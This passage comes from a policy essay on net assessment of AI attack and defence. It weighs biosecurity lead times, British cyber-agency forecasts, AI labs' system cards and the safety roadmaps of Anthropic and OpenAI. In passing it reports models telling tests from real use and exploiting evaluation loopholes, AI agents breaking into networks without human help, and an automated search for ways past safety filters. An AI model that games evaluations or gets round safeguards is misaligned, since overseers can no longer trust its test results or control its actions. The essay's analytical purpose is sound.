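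Better ventilation takes longer because builders have to upgrade schools, hospitals and offices one at a time. National coverage is hard to judge without a survey of those buildings, and a stockpile figure means little unless it excludes expired masks. AI speeds up very little of this work because most of the time goes on manufacturing and installation.

**Rapid countermeasures.** The 100 Days Mission, led by the vaccine funder CEPI, aims to have a vaccine ready for authorisation and large-scale manufacture within 100 days of identifying a new pandemic threat. The first COVID-19 vaccine took 326 days, a figure also given in aghuff's newsletter *The Defender's Advantage*, which argues that well-funded defenders can be faster than attackers. Nobody has yet met the 100-day goal in a pandemic, and it leaves out the time needed to make and deliver doses for a whole population.

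AI may speed up the design of vaccines and drugs. Axios reports that Claude designed proteins that bind to 14 targets, an important early step in developing a drug. But if design took 30 of the 326 days, a model that did it instantly would still leave 296 days of testing and manufacture. Reaching 100 days depends on doing much of the work in advance, including researching related viruses, preparing trial sites to start at once and keeping factories ready.

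Such preparations are easy to lose. In War on the Rocks, an RNA biologist whose laboratory contributed to Moderna's mRNA vaccine for COVID-19 asked Congress to restore recently cut funding for mRNA research. The biologist has a professional interest in the funding, but money approved during an outbreak cannot replace years of missing research.

### How the defences combine

Early detection, cleaner air and vaccines are worth more together than separately. Suppose an outbreak starts with ten infections and doubles every ten days. The health service notices it after 40 days and has a vaccine 100 days later. By then infections have doubled 14 times, to about 164,000. The table shows the effect of changing one or two of these invented assumptions at a time.

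| Detected after | Doubling time once detected | Vaccine ready after a further | Infections by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 days | 10 days | 100 days | about 164,000 |
| 20 days | 10 days | 100 days | about 41,000 |
| 40 days | 20 days | 100 days | about 5,000 |
| 40 days | 20 days | 326 days | about 13 million |

Detecting the outbreak or having a vaccine 20 days sooner would each cut infections to a quarter. Masks and cleaner air do more in this example because they slow every doubling until the vaccine is ready, but they cannot make up for a vaccine that takes as long as the first COVID-19 vaccine did in 2020. The comparison between rows matters more than the totals because real outbreaks do not grow at a constant rate and a vaccine does not stop transmission on the day it is ready.

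### Which measures have to start first

As with the hospitals, a measure has to begin before the threat is proven if its lead time is longer than the warning. The diffusion lag might give defenders several months of warning, but they get none if the first proof is an attack. The following table assumes six months. The figures for the British centre and for vaccines come from the sources above, and the others are rough planning estimates.

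| Measure | Lead time | Must start before proof? |
|---|---|---|
| Tighter restrictions on a closed model | days to weeks | no, if testers look before release |
| Screening at one DNA company | 1 to 6 months | no, but cheap to do now |
| Vaccine for a new pathogen, with preparations in place | 100 days (goal) | the preparations must |
| Vaccine for a new pathogen, at the 2020 pace | 326 days | yes, but nobody knows the pathogen |
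| Mask stockpile | 6 to 18 months | yes |
| Screening law that covers all sellers | 1 to 3 years | yes |
| Trial sites and standby factories | 2 to 5 years | yes |
| Cleaner air in most public buildings | 5 to 10 years | yes |
| New national laboratory | about 8 years | yes |

Much of the rest of the table follows from the fourth row. Defenders cannot start on a vaccine for a pathogen that does not yet exist, so they have to use the slow measures further down the table to shorten the work that follows its discovery.

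This is the main argument for planning over several years. An official with a one-year budget can pay for restrictions on a model or a few months of extra testing, and will tend to favour them because they show results before the next budget. The official can also start building a factory, but can't promise to finish it. If a successor cancels it in the second year, the country has paid for part of a factory and is no better protected. Some spending must also continue indefinitely, because masks expire and staff at a standby factory forget what they don't practise.

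Officials do not have to agree about AI to start. A hypothetical £500 million programme of air cleaning and trial sites that would save £10 billion in any pandemic during its lifetime would pay for itself if the chance of a pandemic in that period were above 5%. If the chance of a natural pandemic is 4%, deliberate attacks need to add only one percentage point for the programme to break even. The case for a measure that works only against engineered pathogens would depend entirely on the chance of a deliberate attack, so officials would need a much better forecast of that chance.

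Lead time should not be the only basis for choosing between measures, because a slow measure can also be a poor one. There is little point in spending eight years on a laboratory if a cheaper network of existing ones would raise the alarm just as early. Moulange, in *Defensive acceleration needs execution, not just good intentions*, criticises researchers for often publishing AI tools for vaccine work without checking whether vaccine developers want them or can use them. He proposes randomised trials with defenders, like those with novices. Such trials could show whether AI substantially shortens a lead time or only speeds up the part that was already short.

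### Does biology favour the attacker?

Bengio and colleagues describe offence as currently favoured in biosecurity. They cite a 2025 RAND study by Casey Aveggio and three colleagues, *Exploring the Offense-Defense Balance of Biology*, which compares the two sides under five headings. Turner (2025), in *Asymmetries in Biosecurity*, summarises them. Four favour the attacker:

- Pathogens spread quickly, while vaccines take time to develop and distribute.
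- Making a pathogen might cost hundreds of thousands of dollars, while protecting everyone costs billions.
- An attacker needs one pathogen, while defenders face more than 1,500 that are known to infect people, besides any that somebody might engineer.
- An attacker can fail and try again, while a single failure by the defenders could be catastrophic.

The defenders' one advantage is access to knowledge and materials. They have more money and can work in the open.

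We cannot tell who is ahead from a score of four to one, because if an attacker cannot overcome the obstacle under the fifth heading, the other four do not matter. The first heading also measures time only from when the pathogen is already spreading. Before that, attackers need time to learn, buy materials and test their work in secret, and the police can use that time to find them. War on the Rocks estimates that designing and deploying an engineered threat takes weeks. That may be true of a well-equipped state laboratory, but in the novice trial about 94% of participants failed to complete the core tasks in eight weeks, although the researchers had supplied everything they needed.

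The cost comparison is misleading because it sets the whole cost of vaccine factories and disease surveillance against one attack, when both also protect people from natural outbreaks. The attacker's figure of thousands of dollars covers only an attempt that works. The ratio defined by Glaser and Kaufmann requires the full cost of success, including training, failures and concealment, and nobody has a reliable figure for that.

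Defences that work against any pathogen weaken the point under the third heading. A good air filter can remove any of 1,500 pathogens without anyone having to identify it first. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) also concludes that attackers have the advantage in biology, largely because cures take so long to develop and many viruses still have none. That argument is strong for vaccines and drugs but hardly applies to masks or ventilation. For now the main limit on these is how few places have them, and Turner lists air disinfection among the investments defenders should make.

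Detection can also change the assessment under the fourth heading, because a failed attempt has few consequences for the attacker only if nobody notices it. Moulange argues that tools for tracing an engineered pathogen to its maker do not help attackers and may deter them. He contrasts these tools with protein design, which can help vaccine makers and weapon makers about equally and so leaves attackers' other advantages in place. He thinks biology favours offence, but he contributed to the Safety Report, so his agreement with it is not fully independent evidence.

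Analysts disagree about how much defence deters biological attack. RAND's August 2026 report treats good public health preparation as a deterrent, since an attack that will achieve little is less tempting. The essay *You don't understand the offense-defense balance pt 1* is sceptical, and rejects the idea that a whole field can have a single offence-defence balance. It imagines a country that has secretly stockpiled contagious weapons but does not use them for fear of infecting its own people. When a neighbour seals the border between them to stop an invasion by somebody else, the weapons become safer to use, so the defensive wall makes a biological attack more likely. The example is contrived, but its point about attackers is sound, since fear of an uncontrolled outbreak may restrain a state but not a lone extremist.

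RAND's headings are therefore best read as reasons why an outbreak is hard to stop once somebody has started it. We can be fairly confident that the attacker has the advantage at that stage, because COVID-19 spread around the world even though a vaccine was developed exceptionally quickly, in 326 days. Whether a small group can start such an outbreak is a separate question. The difficulty of laboratory work is probably still a strong barrier to novices, but we can be only moderately confident of this because the best evidence is more than a year old.

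A group with some trained members is the greater worry, because they can recognise a model's mistakes. We estimate about a 65% chance that AI will help such a group more than it helps the defenders over the next two years, mainly because few of the slow defences could be ready by then. We would lower this estimate if trained participants gained little from 2026 models in a new trial, or if vaccine developers, given an unfamiliar but harmless virus in a rehearsal, had a candidate ready for large-scale manufacture within 100 days.

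## Whether published assessments compare both sides

Governments and AI companies publish a lot about what attackers could do with AI, but very little that compares it with what defenders can do. Of six prominent documents published between January 2024 and March 2026, only one, from a think tank, comes close to a net assessment.

### Six tests

A document can be careful and useful without being a net assessment. To tell the two apart, a reader can ask six questions based on Marshall's method:

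- Did the assessors examine the defenders as well as the attackers?
- Did they name the years they were assessing?
- Did they follow trends, or only describe the present?
- Did they identify asymmetries between the two sides?
- Did they state their confidence clearly enough for someone to check it later?
- Could an official use the result to decide where to spend money?

The first test matters most, because a document that covers only attackers cannot show who is ahead. The last requires a diagnosis precise enough to distinguish, for instance, a shortage of people who find flaws from a shortage of people who repair them. It does not require a recommendation, since Marshall left those out.

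Two of the six documents come from Britain's cyber agency, the NCSC. *The near-term impact of AI on the cyber threat* came out in January 2024 and covered the next two years. *Impact of AI on cyber threat from now to 2027* followed in May 2025. In the United States, Gabbard (2026), the Director of National Intelligence, presented the intelligence agencies' annual threat assessment in March.

Congress had asked for something broader. The Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act of 2022 requires the Secretary of Homeland Security and the head of the Federal Emergency Management Agency to coordinate an assessment of catastrophic and existential risks over the next 30 years. RAND (2024) produced the resulting report. The last two documents are the International AI Safety Report 2026, by Bengio and colleagues, and *Tipping the Scales*, by Withers for the think tank CNAS. A dash in the table means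 no score.

| Document | Both sides | Period | Trends | Asymmetries | Confidence | Resources |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NCSC, January 2024 | mostly attack | two years | mostly attack | among attackers | fixed terms | no |
| NCSC, May 2025 | mostly attack | to 2027 | mostly attack | among defenders | fixed terms | general advice |
| Gabbard, March 2026 | threats | one year | — | — | — | — |
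| RAND, 2024 | hazards and their management | 30 years, set by the Act | yes, in overall risk | — | discusses uncertainty | management options |
| Bengio and colleagues, February 2026 | partly | AI progress to 2030 | yes, in AI capabilities | in biology | in words | no specific advice |
| Withers, September 2025 | yes | no dates in summary | yes | three | no probabilities in summary | seven recommendations |

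### How the defenders appear

In January 2024, the NCSC wrote that better AI defences would offset some of the threat but that "more work is required" to understand how much. More than a year later, it still gave no estimate. It saw a "realistic possibility" that critical systems would become more vulnerable to advanced attackers by 2027, but this assumed that defences would lag or stay the same.

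An assumption like that can badly distort the result. In the earlier example of gangs and hospitals, an assessor who assumed that the hospitals' repairs still took twenty days would conclude that they now finish fifteen days after the gangs, when the true gap is ten. If a backlog were slowing the hospitals' repairs, the assessor would understate the gap instead.

The May 2025 assessment comes nearest to a comparison when it considers who will have AI for defence. NCSC saw only a remote chance that everyone would have it by 2027, so it expected a "digital divide" between systems that keep pace with attackers and a large proportion that do not. This warning is useful to hospitals with old equipment, but NCSC did not estimate how many systems would fall on each side or how fast the gap would grow.

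British officials study AI for defence but have tended to publish that work separately. AISI's *Harnessing frontier AI for cyber defence* introduces a joint article with NCSC on "the other side of this equation", including how AI can harden systems. The Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of five English-speaking countries, went a little further in June 2026. Their agencies expected AI to reshape both attack and defence, according to *Five Eyes on AIs* (2026), a summary by the law firm Mishcon de Reya.

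*How Frontier AI Is Changing Cybersecurity*, from the NI Cyber Security Centre, comes closest to an official verdict. It describes AI as helping attackers in the near term and possibly improving defences later, which agrees with the evidence on hospitals with old systems. But a planner choosing between an 18-month measure and a five-year one needs to know when defences might start to improve.

The American threat assessment is about threats, which Gabbard described as those "facing U.S. citizens, our Homeland, and our interests". Wang (2026), in *ODNI Releases 2026 Threat Assessment*, explains that the assessment looks at the coming year and lists AI beside quantum computing as a technological challenge. It also includes a little about defence, since the agencies credit recent homeland security work with positive effects (HSToday, *ODNI Releases 2026 Annual Threat Assessment of U.S. Intelligence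 Community*). The agencies did not set out to write a net assessment and should not be faulted for that, but it would be a mistake to use their report as one.

RAND researchers examined six hazards, including asteroids and supervolcanoes, which do not react to anything a government builds. A method that covers all six has to compare them by likelihood and harm, so the result is a risk assessment. RAND's summary reports that overall catastrophic risk has been rising and will probably rise further over the coming decade, while the risk from asteroids, comets and supervolcanoes should stay constant. Congress can use this to decide which hazards deserve more attention, but it would need a further study to learn whether defences against any one of them are keeping up.

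The Safety Report comes closer to comparing both sides. It covers societal resilience as well as attacks, and it judges that biology currently favours offence. It also considers that AI progress up to 2030 could slow, continue at its recent rate or accelerate dramatically. It makes no specific policy recommendations. More than 100 experts contributed, and its advisory panel included nominees from over 30 countries and organisations.

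The comparison is weak because the two sides are measured differently. Bengio and colleagues report that AI agents can now reliably complete some coding tasks that take a programmer about half an hour, up from under ten minutes a year earlier. Among the main developments they list, the nearest figure for defence is that 12 companies published or updated safety frameworks in 2025, which describe how they plan to manage the risks of more capable models. Having more frameworks may be better, but we can't tell from the count whether a gang would find it any harder to attack a hospital.

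### Asymmetries and money

The NCSC assessments identify important differences, but mostly within offence rather than between offence and defence. In 2024 the agency rated how much AI would help three groups of attackers at five stages of an operation. It expected novices to gain most in phishing (tricking people into giving up passwords) and nothing in moving between computers inside a network. These ratings would help a hospital decide whether to train its staff or monitor its network first, but they do not show whether the training would work against AI-improved phishing.

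*Tipping the Scales* is the only one of the six documents built around differences between attackers and defenders in one contest. Withers thinks AI has so far helped defenders on balance, but gives three reasons why this could change. Running the most powerful models may become too expensive for a defender with thousands of systems, while an attacker can pay for a few. AI could also remove the human labour that slows down large attacks. The third reason is that AI's unreliability is less of a problem for attackers who do not mind collateral damage.

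The evidence that labour matters comes from Russia's 2022 invasion of Ukraine. Many experts had expected a decisive cyber offensive, but cyberattacks played a fairly modest role. Withers attributes this partly to the months of planning and thousands of hours of work that sophisticated attacks need. If labour was the main constraint, an AI model that does this work could change the outcome of the next war. It would make less difference if cyberattacks mattered little because armies can do more damage with missiles.

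The argument about cost already looks weaker than it did in September 2025. A typical GPT-6.2 Astra run on Zero Energy cost $168. At that price, a health ministry could test 200 hospital networks for $33,600, or for $336,000 if a real hospital cost ten times as much. Monitoring the networks and repairing what the tests found would cost far more. So the asymmetry may persist, but more in the cost of repairs and staff than in the cost of running models.

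Withers makes seven recommendations, including research that favours defenders and more money for the American office that enforces export controls on AI. Marshall would have left the recommendations to officials, but the diagnosis is separate enough for a reader to judge it on its own.

NCSC has become more direct about spending, and its *Cyber chief* calls for urgent investment in resilience. In its November 2026 annual review, the agency blamed the danger largely on organisations that had neglected their computers for years, which fits the PHP evidence. A hospital with £1 million to spend would still need to know whether replacing old equipment reduces its risk more than hiring somebody to install patches.

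### What the laboratories measure

AI companies publish system cards, which describe a new model's test results and safeguards, and some also publish broader risk reports. The capability thresholds used in these documents depend on what the model can do and, in some cases, how the company has restricted it. Society's defences mostly appear as an assumption about the target of an attack.

OpenAI's "Critical" level for cybersecurity depends on what a model can do to well-protected systems, so OpenAI can apply it without knowing how many hospitals are well protected. Suppose two models released a year apart get identical test results, and during that year every hospital cuts its patching time from twenty days to five. The two system cards would look the same, even though the second model was less dangerous to hospitals.

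Laboratories have some information about defenders because they supply defenders with models. Anthropic could spend a year tracking the defenders who used Mythos Preview and publish the share of flaws repaired and the share of users who installed the repairs. It would need help from software maintainers and firms such as Censys that scan the internet. Nobody would have to reveal the details of an unpatched flaw.

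The documents are better suited to assessing loss of control. The laboratory is the main defender against this risk, so a system card that covers a model's misbehaviour and the company's controls describes both sides. A reader could compare several cards to see whether the controls are keeping up with the misbehaviour.

The readings may be wrong. Bengio and colleagues report that models now more often distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations, so testers could miss a dangerous ability. The company also has an interest in a result that lets it release its product. An outside assessor would need access to the model and records of how often its controls had failed.

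### How the official predictions turned out

We can check several of NCSC's dated predictions against what had happened by late 2026. The agency uses a fixed scale on which "unlikely" means a chance of roughly 25% to 35% and "almost certain" means at least 95%. A single wrong prediction is therefore a much more serious failure if the agency said "almost certain" than if it said "unlikely".

In January 2024, the NCSC thought that attackers were unlikely to achieve the more advanced uses of AI before 2025, and that these uses were highly likely to be limited to groups with expertise, money and good training data. The best-documented early case, the state-sponsored spying campaign that Anthropic disclosed in November 2025, fits both the date and the type of attacker.

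The reasoning has proved less accurate. NCSC had expected training data to remain crucial, but the group behind that campaign used a commercial product that someone else had trained. An official who acted on the reasoning might have worked on keeping data from attackers and given too little attention to how companies check their customers.

The NCSC called it "almost certain" that AI would increase the volume and impact of attacks over the two years from January 2024, but the published figures cannot confirm this. The Record's *UK cyber agency handling four major incidents a week* (2026) reported in April that the number of nationally significant incidents had held fairly steady since the previous October. Four a week would be about 200 a year, but ITPro's *‘AI is accelerating a cybersecurity problem many organizations already had’* gives 80 for the year to August 2026. The two counts may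 use different definitions, so they cannot be combined to show a trend. Neither separates attacks that used AI from those that did not.

The prediction was also hard to disprove. NCSC wrote that a rise in the volume, complexity and impact of attacks would indicate that attackers were using AI effectively. But recorded attacks could also rise because of a war, or because more victims report them. A better prediction would have named a measure whose rise only AI could plausibly explain, such as the share of investigated intrusions in which an AI agent chose most of the steps.

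By May 2025, the time between a flaw's disclosure and its exploitation had already shrunk to days, and NCSC was almost certain that AI would reduce it further. Attempts to exploit the PHP flaws began before the official repair, which fits this prediction, though leaks may have helped the attackers. The prediction was probably right, but one famous incident is weaker evidence than an average over hundreds of ordinary ones.

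In May 2025, NCSC judged that fully automated, end-to-end advanced attacks were unlikely up to 2027 and that skilled people would have to stay involved. By December 2026, two models had broken into Zero Energy without help. Arguably these were not advanced attacks, because that network had no security team, but OpenAI's agents had already broken into a real company, Hugging Face, in July.

This prediction underestimated how fast model capabilities would advance. It may still be right about hostile groups, since no public case shows criminals or a foreign state running an entire advanced attack without people. The difference matters to anyone who planned around the forecast. A hospital that ordered a measure with an 18-month lead time in May 2025 would have received it in November 2026, just before the Zero Energy results. A hospital that read "unlikely" as "no" and waited until 2027 to order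 would have received it more than a year after those results.

Four predictions are too few to measure how well an agency judges probabilities. In these four, NCSC correctly predicted the direction of change and which attackers would go first, but it underestimated automation. None of the four addressed whether defenders would become stronger or weaker relative to attackers. The forecast about critical systems did, but it is hard to score because it assumed that defences would lag or stay the same. British officials have since repaired flaws in government systems, but without a measure of both sides we cannot say whether defences have improved enough to keep up with attackers.

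NCSC's *Artificial intelligence and cyber intrusion* makes new predictions, which run to 2028. By that year, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Chief Warns of AI Ransomware Threat to UK Critical Infrastructure*, NCSC thinks it "highly likely" that financially motivated hackers will use AI-powered malicious software against targets such as power stations and hospitals. Somebody should define "AI-powered" now. The prediction may come true very soon if the term includes any program that a model helped to write, but it is a much stronger claim if the program has to query a model during the attack.

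Annual publication is also slow for this subject. The review came out on 3 November 2026, and in December the NCSC published Haigh's article *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response*. With a stated trigger for revision, such as a model's first success against a hardened network, readers would know in advance when to expect a revised forecast.

### Secret assessments

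Marshall's assessments were mostly secret, so a government could have an excellent one on AI that outsiders have never seen. Some related work did begin in secret. In May 2025, Pat McFadden, then the British minister responsible for cybersecurity, said the government was "declassifying an intelligence assessment" about AI and cyberattacks (teiss, 2025). The public cannot tell how much the government left out, or whether officials had a separate comparison with Britain's defences.

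A written assessment could be kept secret more easily than the work behind it. A spy agency can learn about Chinese hackers without telling anyone, but it has to ask thousands of hospitals and companies, or scan their systems, to find out how quickly they install patches. NCSC already has some of this information. In the year to August 2026, its warning service told 8,500 organisations about suspected break-ins, and it later sent 110,000 notices about the PHP flaws. If the agency went back to the same organisations every few months and recorded which had made repairs, it would have the defenders' half of a net assessment.

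ONA was also partly visible to outsiders, who knew who ran it and roughly what it cost. Some of its conclusions became public years later through people who had worked there. A comparable effort on AI would probably need a named office and contracts with outside researchers, and it might run exercises in which attackers and defenders both use current models. Officials might also start to talk more like net assessors. Richard Horne, the head of the NCSC, has called cyber risk an "ongoing contest between capable adversaries", according to Computer Weekly, although an official can use that language without having the analysis.

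Budgets are more informative, because officials have to choose between uses of the money. In October 2026 the British government announced £70 million for a centre to deal with exposed and vulnerable systems, £60 million for the first phase of a national "Cyber Shield", and £120 million for AISI, which mainly studies models. A government that had identified slow patching as the main weakness would probably spend money on exposed systems. But ministers announced the spending three days after the PHP repair, and could have made the same choice from news coverage alone.

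We estimate about a 60% chance that at least one government has a secret comparison of AI attack and defence in cyberspace. Several have the intelligence and staff to make one, and a Pentagon committee has yet to issue a report on AI. The chance that such a comparison includes repeated measurements of civilian defences is lower, perhaps 25%, because there is little sign that anyone is collecting them.

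Even a good secret assessment would reach few of the people who have to act on it. Hospital managers, PHP's part-time contractors and most staff at AI companies have no security clearance. Without the assessment, a hospital could replace the wrong equipment first, much as secrecy led RAND to misjudge the Soviet bombers. A government with a secret assessment would therefore need to publish at least the measurements of its own side and the conclusions that defenders can use.

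## Turning an assessment into a programme with dated goals

Once an assessment has found that hospitals are losing ground because they patch slowly and run old equipment, officials have to decide what should change, by when, and who will be responsible. AI laboratories have published dated plans for their own work, and by late 2026 enough of those dates had passed to see how well the plans had worked.

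### The parts of a programme

A programme starts from one objective, stated as a result, such as "Hospitals restore emergency care within a day of an attack". "Improve hospital cybersecurity" is too vague, because almost any spending would satisfy it. Officials divide the work into lines, such as faster patching, replacing old systems and rehearsing recovery, and give each line a few dated goals.

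An outsider should be able to check each goal, so each one needs a measure, a starting value, a date, and data that the people doing the work do not control. Goals for inputs, such as money or staff, are the easiest to promise, but an outsider can learn little about results from them, as with defensive budgets.

Every goal also needs an owner, a named person who controls enough of the money and staff to reach it. The owner has to know what work other people must finish first. Planners should write the triggers for action in advance, because during a crisis it is easy to find a good reason to wait. They should also agree what stops first if money runs short. Otherwise managers will tend to cut whatever shows no result that year, often the slow measures.

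The table sets out one invented goal for the hospitals.

| Part | Example |
|---|---|
| Objective | Hospitals restore emergency care within a day of an attack |
| Line of work | Faster patching |
| Measure | Share of internet-facing systems with an urgent patch installed within seven days |
| Dated goals | From 40% in January 2027 to 60% by December 2027 and 80% by December 2028 |
| Owner | The health ministry's head of hospital security |
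| Outside check | Auditors pick a recent patch and inspect 400 systems at random |
| Dependencies | Suppliers approve patches within three days; another team replaces old systems |
| Trigger | If an open-weight model breaks into a hardened test network, hospitals have 14 days to disconnect every unpatchable system that emergency care can do without |
| First to stop | New features for hospital websites |
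| Last to stop | Rehearsals of restoring records from backups |

The auditors choose the patch afterwards so that nobody can prepare for it. With 400 systems, their estimate should be within about four percentage points of the true figure 19 times out of 20. They could easily tell 80% from 60%, though not from 78%.

The dependency on old systems matters most. If 30% of the systems are too old for any patch, faster patching alone cannot take the share above 70%. If hospitals patch 90% of their newer systems within the week, those systems must make up about 89% of the total to reach 80% overall. Hospitals would therefore have to replace nearly two-thirds of the old systems by December 2028, which an owner who controls only the patching team cannot do.

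### Anthropic's roadmap

Among AI laboratories, Anthropic has the nearest thing to such a programme. In February 2026, its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) replaced much of its earlier safety policy with two kinds of document. Risk Reports estimate the danger from all its deployed models, and a Frontier Safety Roadmap lists public goals with target dates. Anthropic calls the roadmap a "forcing function", meaning that a public date should make departments work together. Anthropic logs every change to the roadmap, and its *Previous goals* keeps the original wording of goals it has finished, altered or dropped.

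| Goal | Target date | Status on 19 October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Choose and start one to three ambitious security projects | 1 April 2026 | done; two projects under way by 2 April |
| Internal report on how long to keep customers' data | 1 April 2026 | done on 29 March; no new goal followed |
| Policy proposals for managing AI risk across the industry | 1 July 2026 | done, according to an entry of 8 July |
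| Plan and costs for an extremely secure research environment | 15 May, later 30 September 2026 | "broadly achieved" |
| Prototype for proving which model produced an output | 30 September 2026 | done |
| Checks that Claude's training and behaviour match its published constitution | 1 October 2026 | retired, partly done |
| Automated search for ways past its safeguards | 1 January 2027 | done on 6 October 2026 |
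| Policy proposal on evaluators embedded in AI companies | 15 December 2026 | open |
| Automated investigation of attacks that use its models | 1 January 2027 | open |
| Central records of all critical AI development work | 1 January 2027 | open |
| Policy framework for the pace of AI development | 15 January 2027 | open |
| Broad upgrade of internal security | 1 July 2027 | open |

This is a fairly good record for eight months. Anthropic finished most of what fell due, and it completed the automated search almost three months early. Ten days before the deadline for the secure environment, it moved the date and explained that it wanted the same people to work on the broad security upgrade, which it thought would do more good.

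The automated search is the best goal on the list, because Anthropic said in February how it would judge success. Its system had to match or exceed the combined findings of everyone in its bug bounty, which pays outsiders to find ways past its filters. Across 24 combinations of eight questions and three generations of filters, the system beat the best human entry in 23 and equalled it in one. It did in a day or two what took people weeks or months. However, Anthropic ran the comparison itself and tested only filters for biological weapons, although the goal also mentioned chemical ones. The result is also a warning, since a well-funded attacker might automate the same search.

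Most of the other goals are harder for an outsider to judge. Anyone can read the policy proposals, but only Anthropic knows whether its report on data retention was any good. In its summary of the security upgrade, Anthropic promises "a strong majority" of the improvements on a list, which nobody can check without the list and a number for "strong majority". Anthropic redacts some details from the public version to avoid helping attackers, but it shares the full version with its full-time staff, its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which oversees the company. Those readers could check more, and since April the Trust has been able to request an outside review of a Risk Report.

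The retired goal deserves the most attention. Anthropic had planned routine checks of a sample of its training data against Claude's constitution, the document that describes how it wants the model to behave. It tried the checks and sensibly stopped running them routinely after deciding that they found nothing its other reviews had missed. But Anthropic also admits that it tested its arguments for the model's safety less extensively than it had intended, so it retired the goal with that part unfinished. After 19 October the roadmap had no new dated goal for alignment, the work most closely related to loss of control. Anthropic promised only to update the public constitution within 90 days of using a model trained on a newer version.

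### The dropped pledge to pause

The same rewrite removed Anthropic's best-known trigger. The first version of the policy, in 2023, defined capability levels and the protections each would require, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an assessment by the AI policy research institute GovAI. Many readers understood this as a promise to stop if a model's capabilities went beyond what its protections could handle. Semafor reported in February 2026 that under the new version Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

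Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, explained it in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. He was concerned about commitments that bind Anthropic while other developers keep no similar ones, and he thought some of the old requirements had distorted the company's safety work. He accepted that Anthropic was responsible for the impression that it had committed to pausing even if others did not. His concern reflects a familiar argument that if one careful company stops and the rest continue, less careful companies will still build the most capable models.

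The argument has an obvious weakness. If every company will pause only when the others do, none will pause first. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger thezvi concluded that Anthropic now had "almost no meaningful commitments at all around decisions about model releases". He objected that the company promises to make a good argument for each release and then decides for itself what counts as one.

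On balance, GovAI sided with Anthropic. It preferred that the company be honest about its constraints rather than make commitments it would not keep, but said the effect would depend on how Anthropic carried out the change and how others reacted. Their reaction matters because 11 other companies had adopted similar frameworks, and lawmakers in California, New York and the European Union had drawn on them.

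In April, Anthropic added a sentence clarifying that it remains free to pause whenever it sees fit. This is much weaker than a trigger because it doesn't oblige Anthropic to pause. Under the roadmap's one real trigger, Anthropic will extend its strongest current protections to more uses if it finds that a model could significantly help moderately resourced teams with experts to make weapons far deadlier than COVID-19. The roadmap states no consequence for missing a date, so Anthropic can release a new model even if the security upgrade is late.

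Precise rules are uncomfortable for the companies that adopt them. In 2024, Anthropic reported that it had finished one round of tests three days after its three-month deadline. It then lengthened the interval between tests to six months to avoid rushing them. Outsiders could object to this change only because the original rule specified a number.

### OpenAI's 20% promise

OpenAI's best-known safety commitment also included a number, but nobody could check it. *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) announced a team to work out how to control AI systems much cleverer than people. The company said it was dedicating "20% of the compute we’ve secured to date over the next four years" to the problem. (Compute is computing power, mostly in the form of specialised chips.) The team aimed to solve the core technical problems by July 2027.

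The team lasted less than a year. *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024) reports that OpenAI disbanded it in May 2024, after both its leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, had left. The roughly 25 remaining members moved to other teams. Half a dozen people familiar with the work told Kahn that the team had never received anything close to the promised 20%, and that senior managers had repeatedly turned down its requests for more chips. The team still published research, including experiments in which a weaker model supervised a stronger one, but the shortage held up its more ambitious ideas.

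Kahn's sources were anonymous, and OpenAI did not respond to his questions. Leike said publicly that the team had sometimes been "struggling for compute", which makes the general account credible. The team's exact share of compute is less certain. Tech Brew relays a later New Yorker report that the team got about 1% to 2%, on the oldest hardware.

Even a verified figure of 1% or 2% would not have proved that OpenAI was breaking its promise. One of Kahn's sources said that nobody had told the team how to calculate the 20%. Suppose, to use an invented number, that OpenAI had 100,000 chips in July 2023. The promise could have meant any of the following:

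- 20,000 chips for each of the four years.
- 5,000 chips for each of the four years, because 5% a year adds up to 20%.
- 1,000 or 2,000 chips for three years, and most of the total in the fourth.

Under the first reading, the team would get four times as much computing as under the second or third. Under the third, a team that got 1% in its first year would still have been on schedule, and nobody could have said the promise was broken before the last year.

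The total was also ambiguous. If OpenAI's stock of chips had doubled between 2023 and 2024, 2% of the 2024 stock would have been 4% of the 2023 stock. The announcement dedicated the computing power to the problem rather than to one team, and said that many teams would contribute, so OpenAI could have counted work done elsewhere in the company.

OpenAI could have settled most of this by publishing a short table every three months showing the computing power it had secured by July 2023, the amount used for this research since then, and the teams included. Kahn notes that OpenAI already reassessed its allocation of computing power every quarter, so it had at least some of these figures. Even a complete table would have measured only an input. A team could use its entire 20% and make no progress on the problem, so a programme also needs goals for results.

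### A date for automated research

In October 2025, OpenAI announced a dated goal for capability, an automated AI researcher by March 2028, and it repeated the goal in *Research acceleration* (September 2026). Its Superalignment team had earlier planned to build an automated alignment researcher of roughly human ability, and hoped to finish its work by July 2027. On that schedule, the safety research would have come about eight months before the general AI researcher, but OpenAI dropped the July 2027 date when it disbanded the team.

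No comparable date for safety appears to have replaced it. In August 2026, OpenAI said it was rewriting its Preparedness Framework, the policy that contains its "Critical" threshold. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training* notes that much of the framework dated to 2023. OpenAI's *Safety* page listed nine posts between 7 October and 9 November, and none was titled as a new framework.

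OpenAI might reply that safety work should depend on conditions rather than dates. Amelia Glaese, its vice president of research and safety, took this view of paused training in Business Today's *OpenAI to tighten AI safety rules after AI agents hacked startup*, saying that staff could not proceed until their work met the new requirements, for "as long as it takes". This is arguably safer than a deadline, which can tempt managers to declare a job finished. But conditions reassure only those outsiders who can see them, and they do not establish when slow work must start. Work on a control with an 18-month lead time had to begin by September 2026 for the control to be ready for March 2028.

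Anthropic sets safety goals alongside its forecast that its systems could, as soon as early 2027, fully automate or dramatically speed up the work of large research teams. It expects to have met most of its roadmap goals by then, but the broad security upgrade is not due until July 2027. Anthropic also still lists systematic alignment audits and other measures for upholding Claude's constitution among the things it expects to have achieved, although it retired that goal on the day it last updated the page.

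Outside checks on both companies may improve. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, announced that four research organisations, including METR, would evaluate its alignment, safeguards and monitoring from inside the company. If asked, assessors with this access could also check a promise about computing power.

### Triggers

A good trigger specifies an observation, who makes it, what action must follow and how soon. It should also specify the conditions for resuming work. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI introduced a rule that comes close to this.

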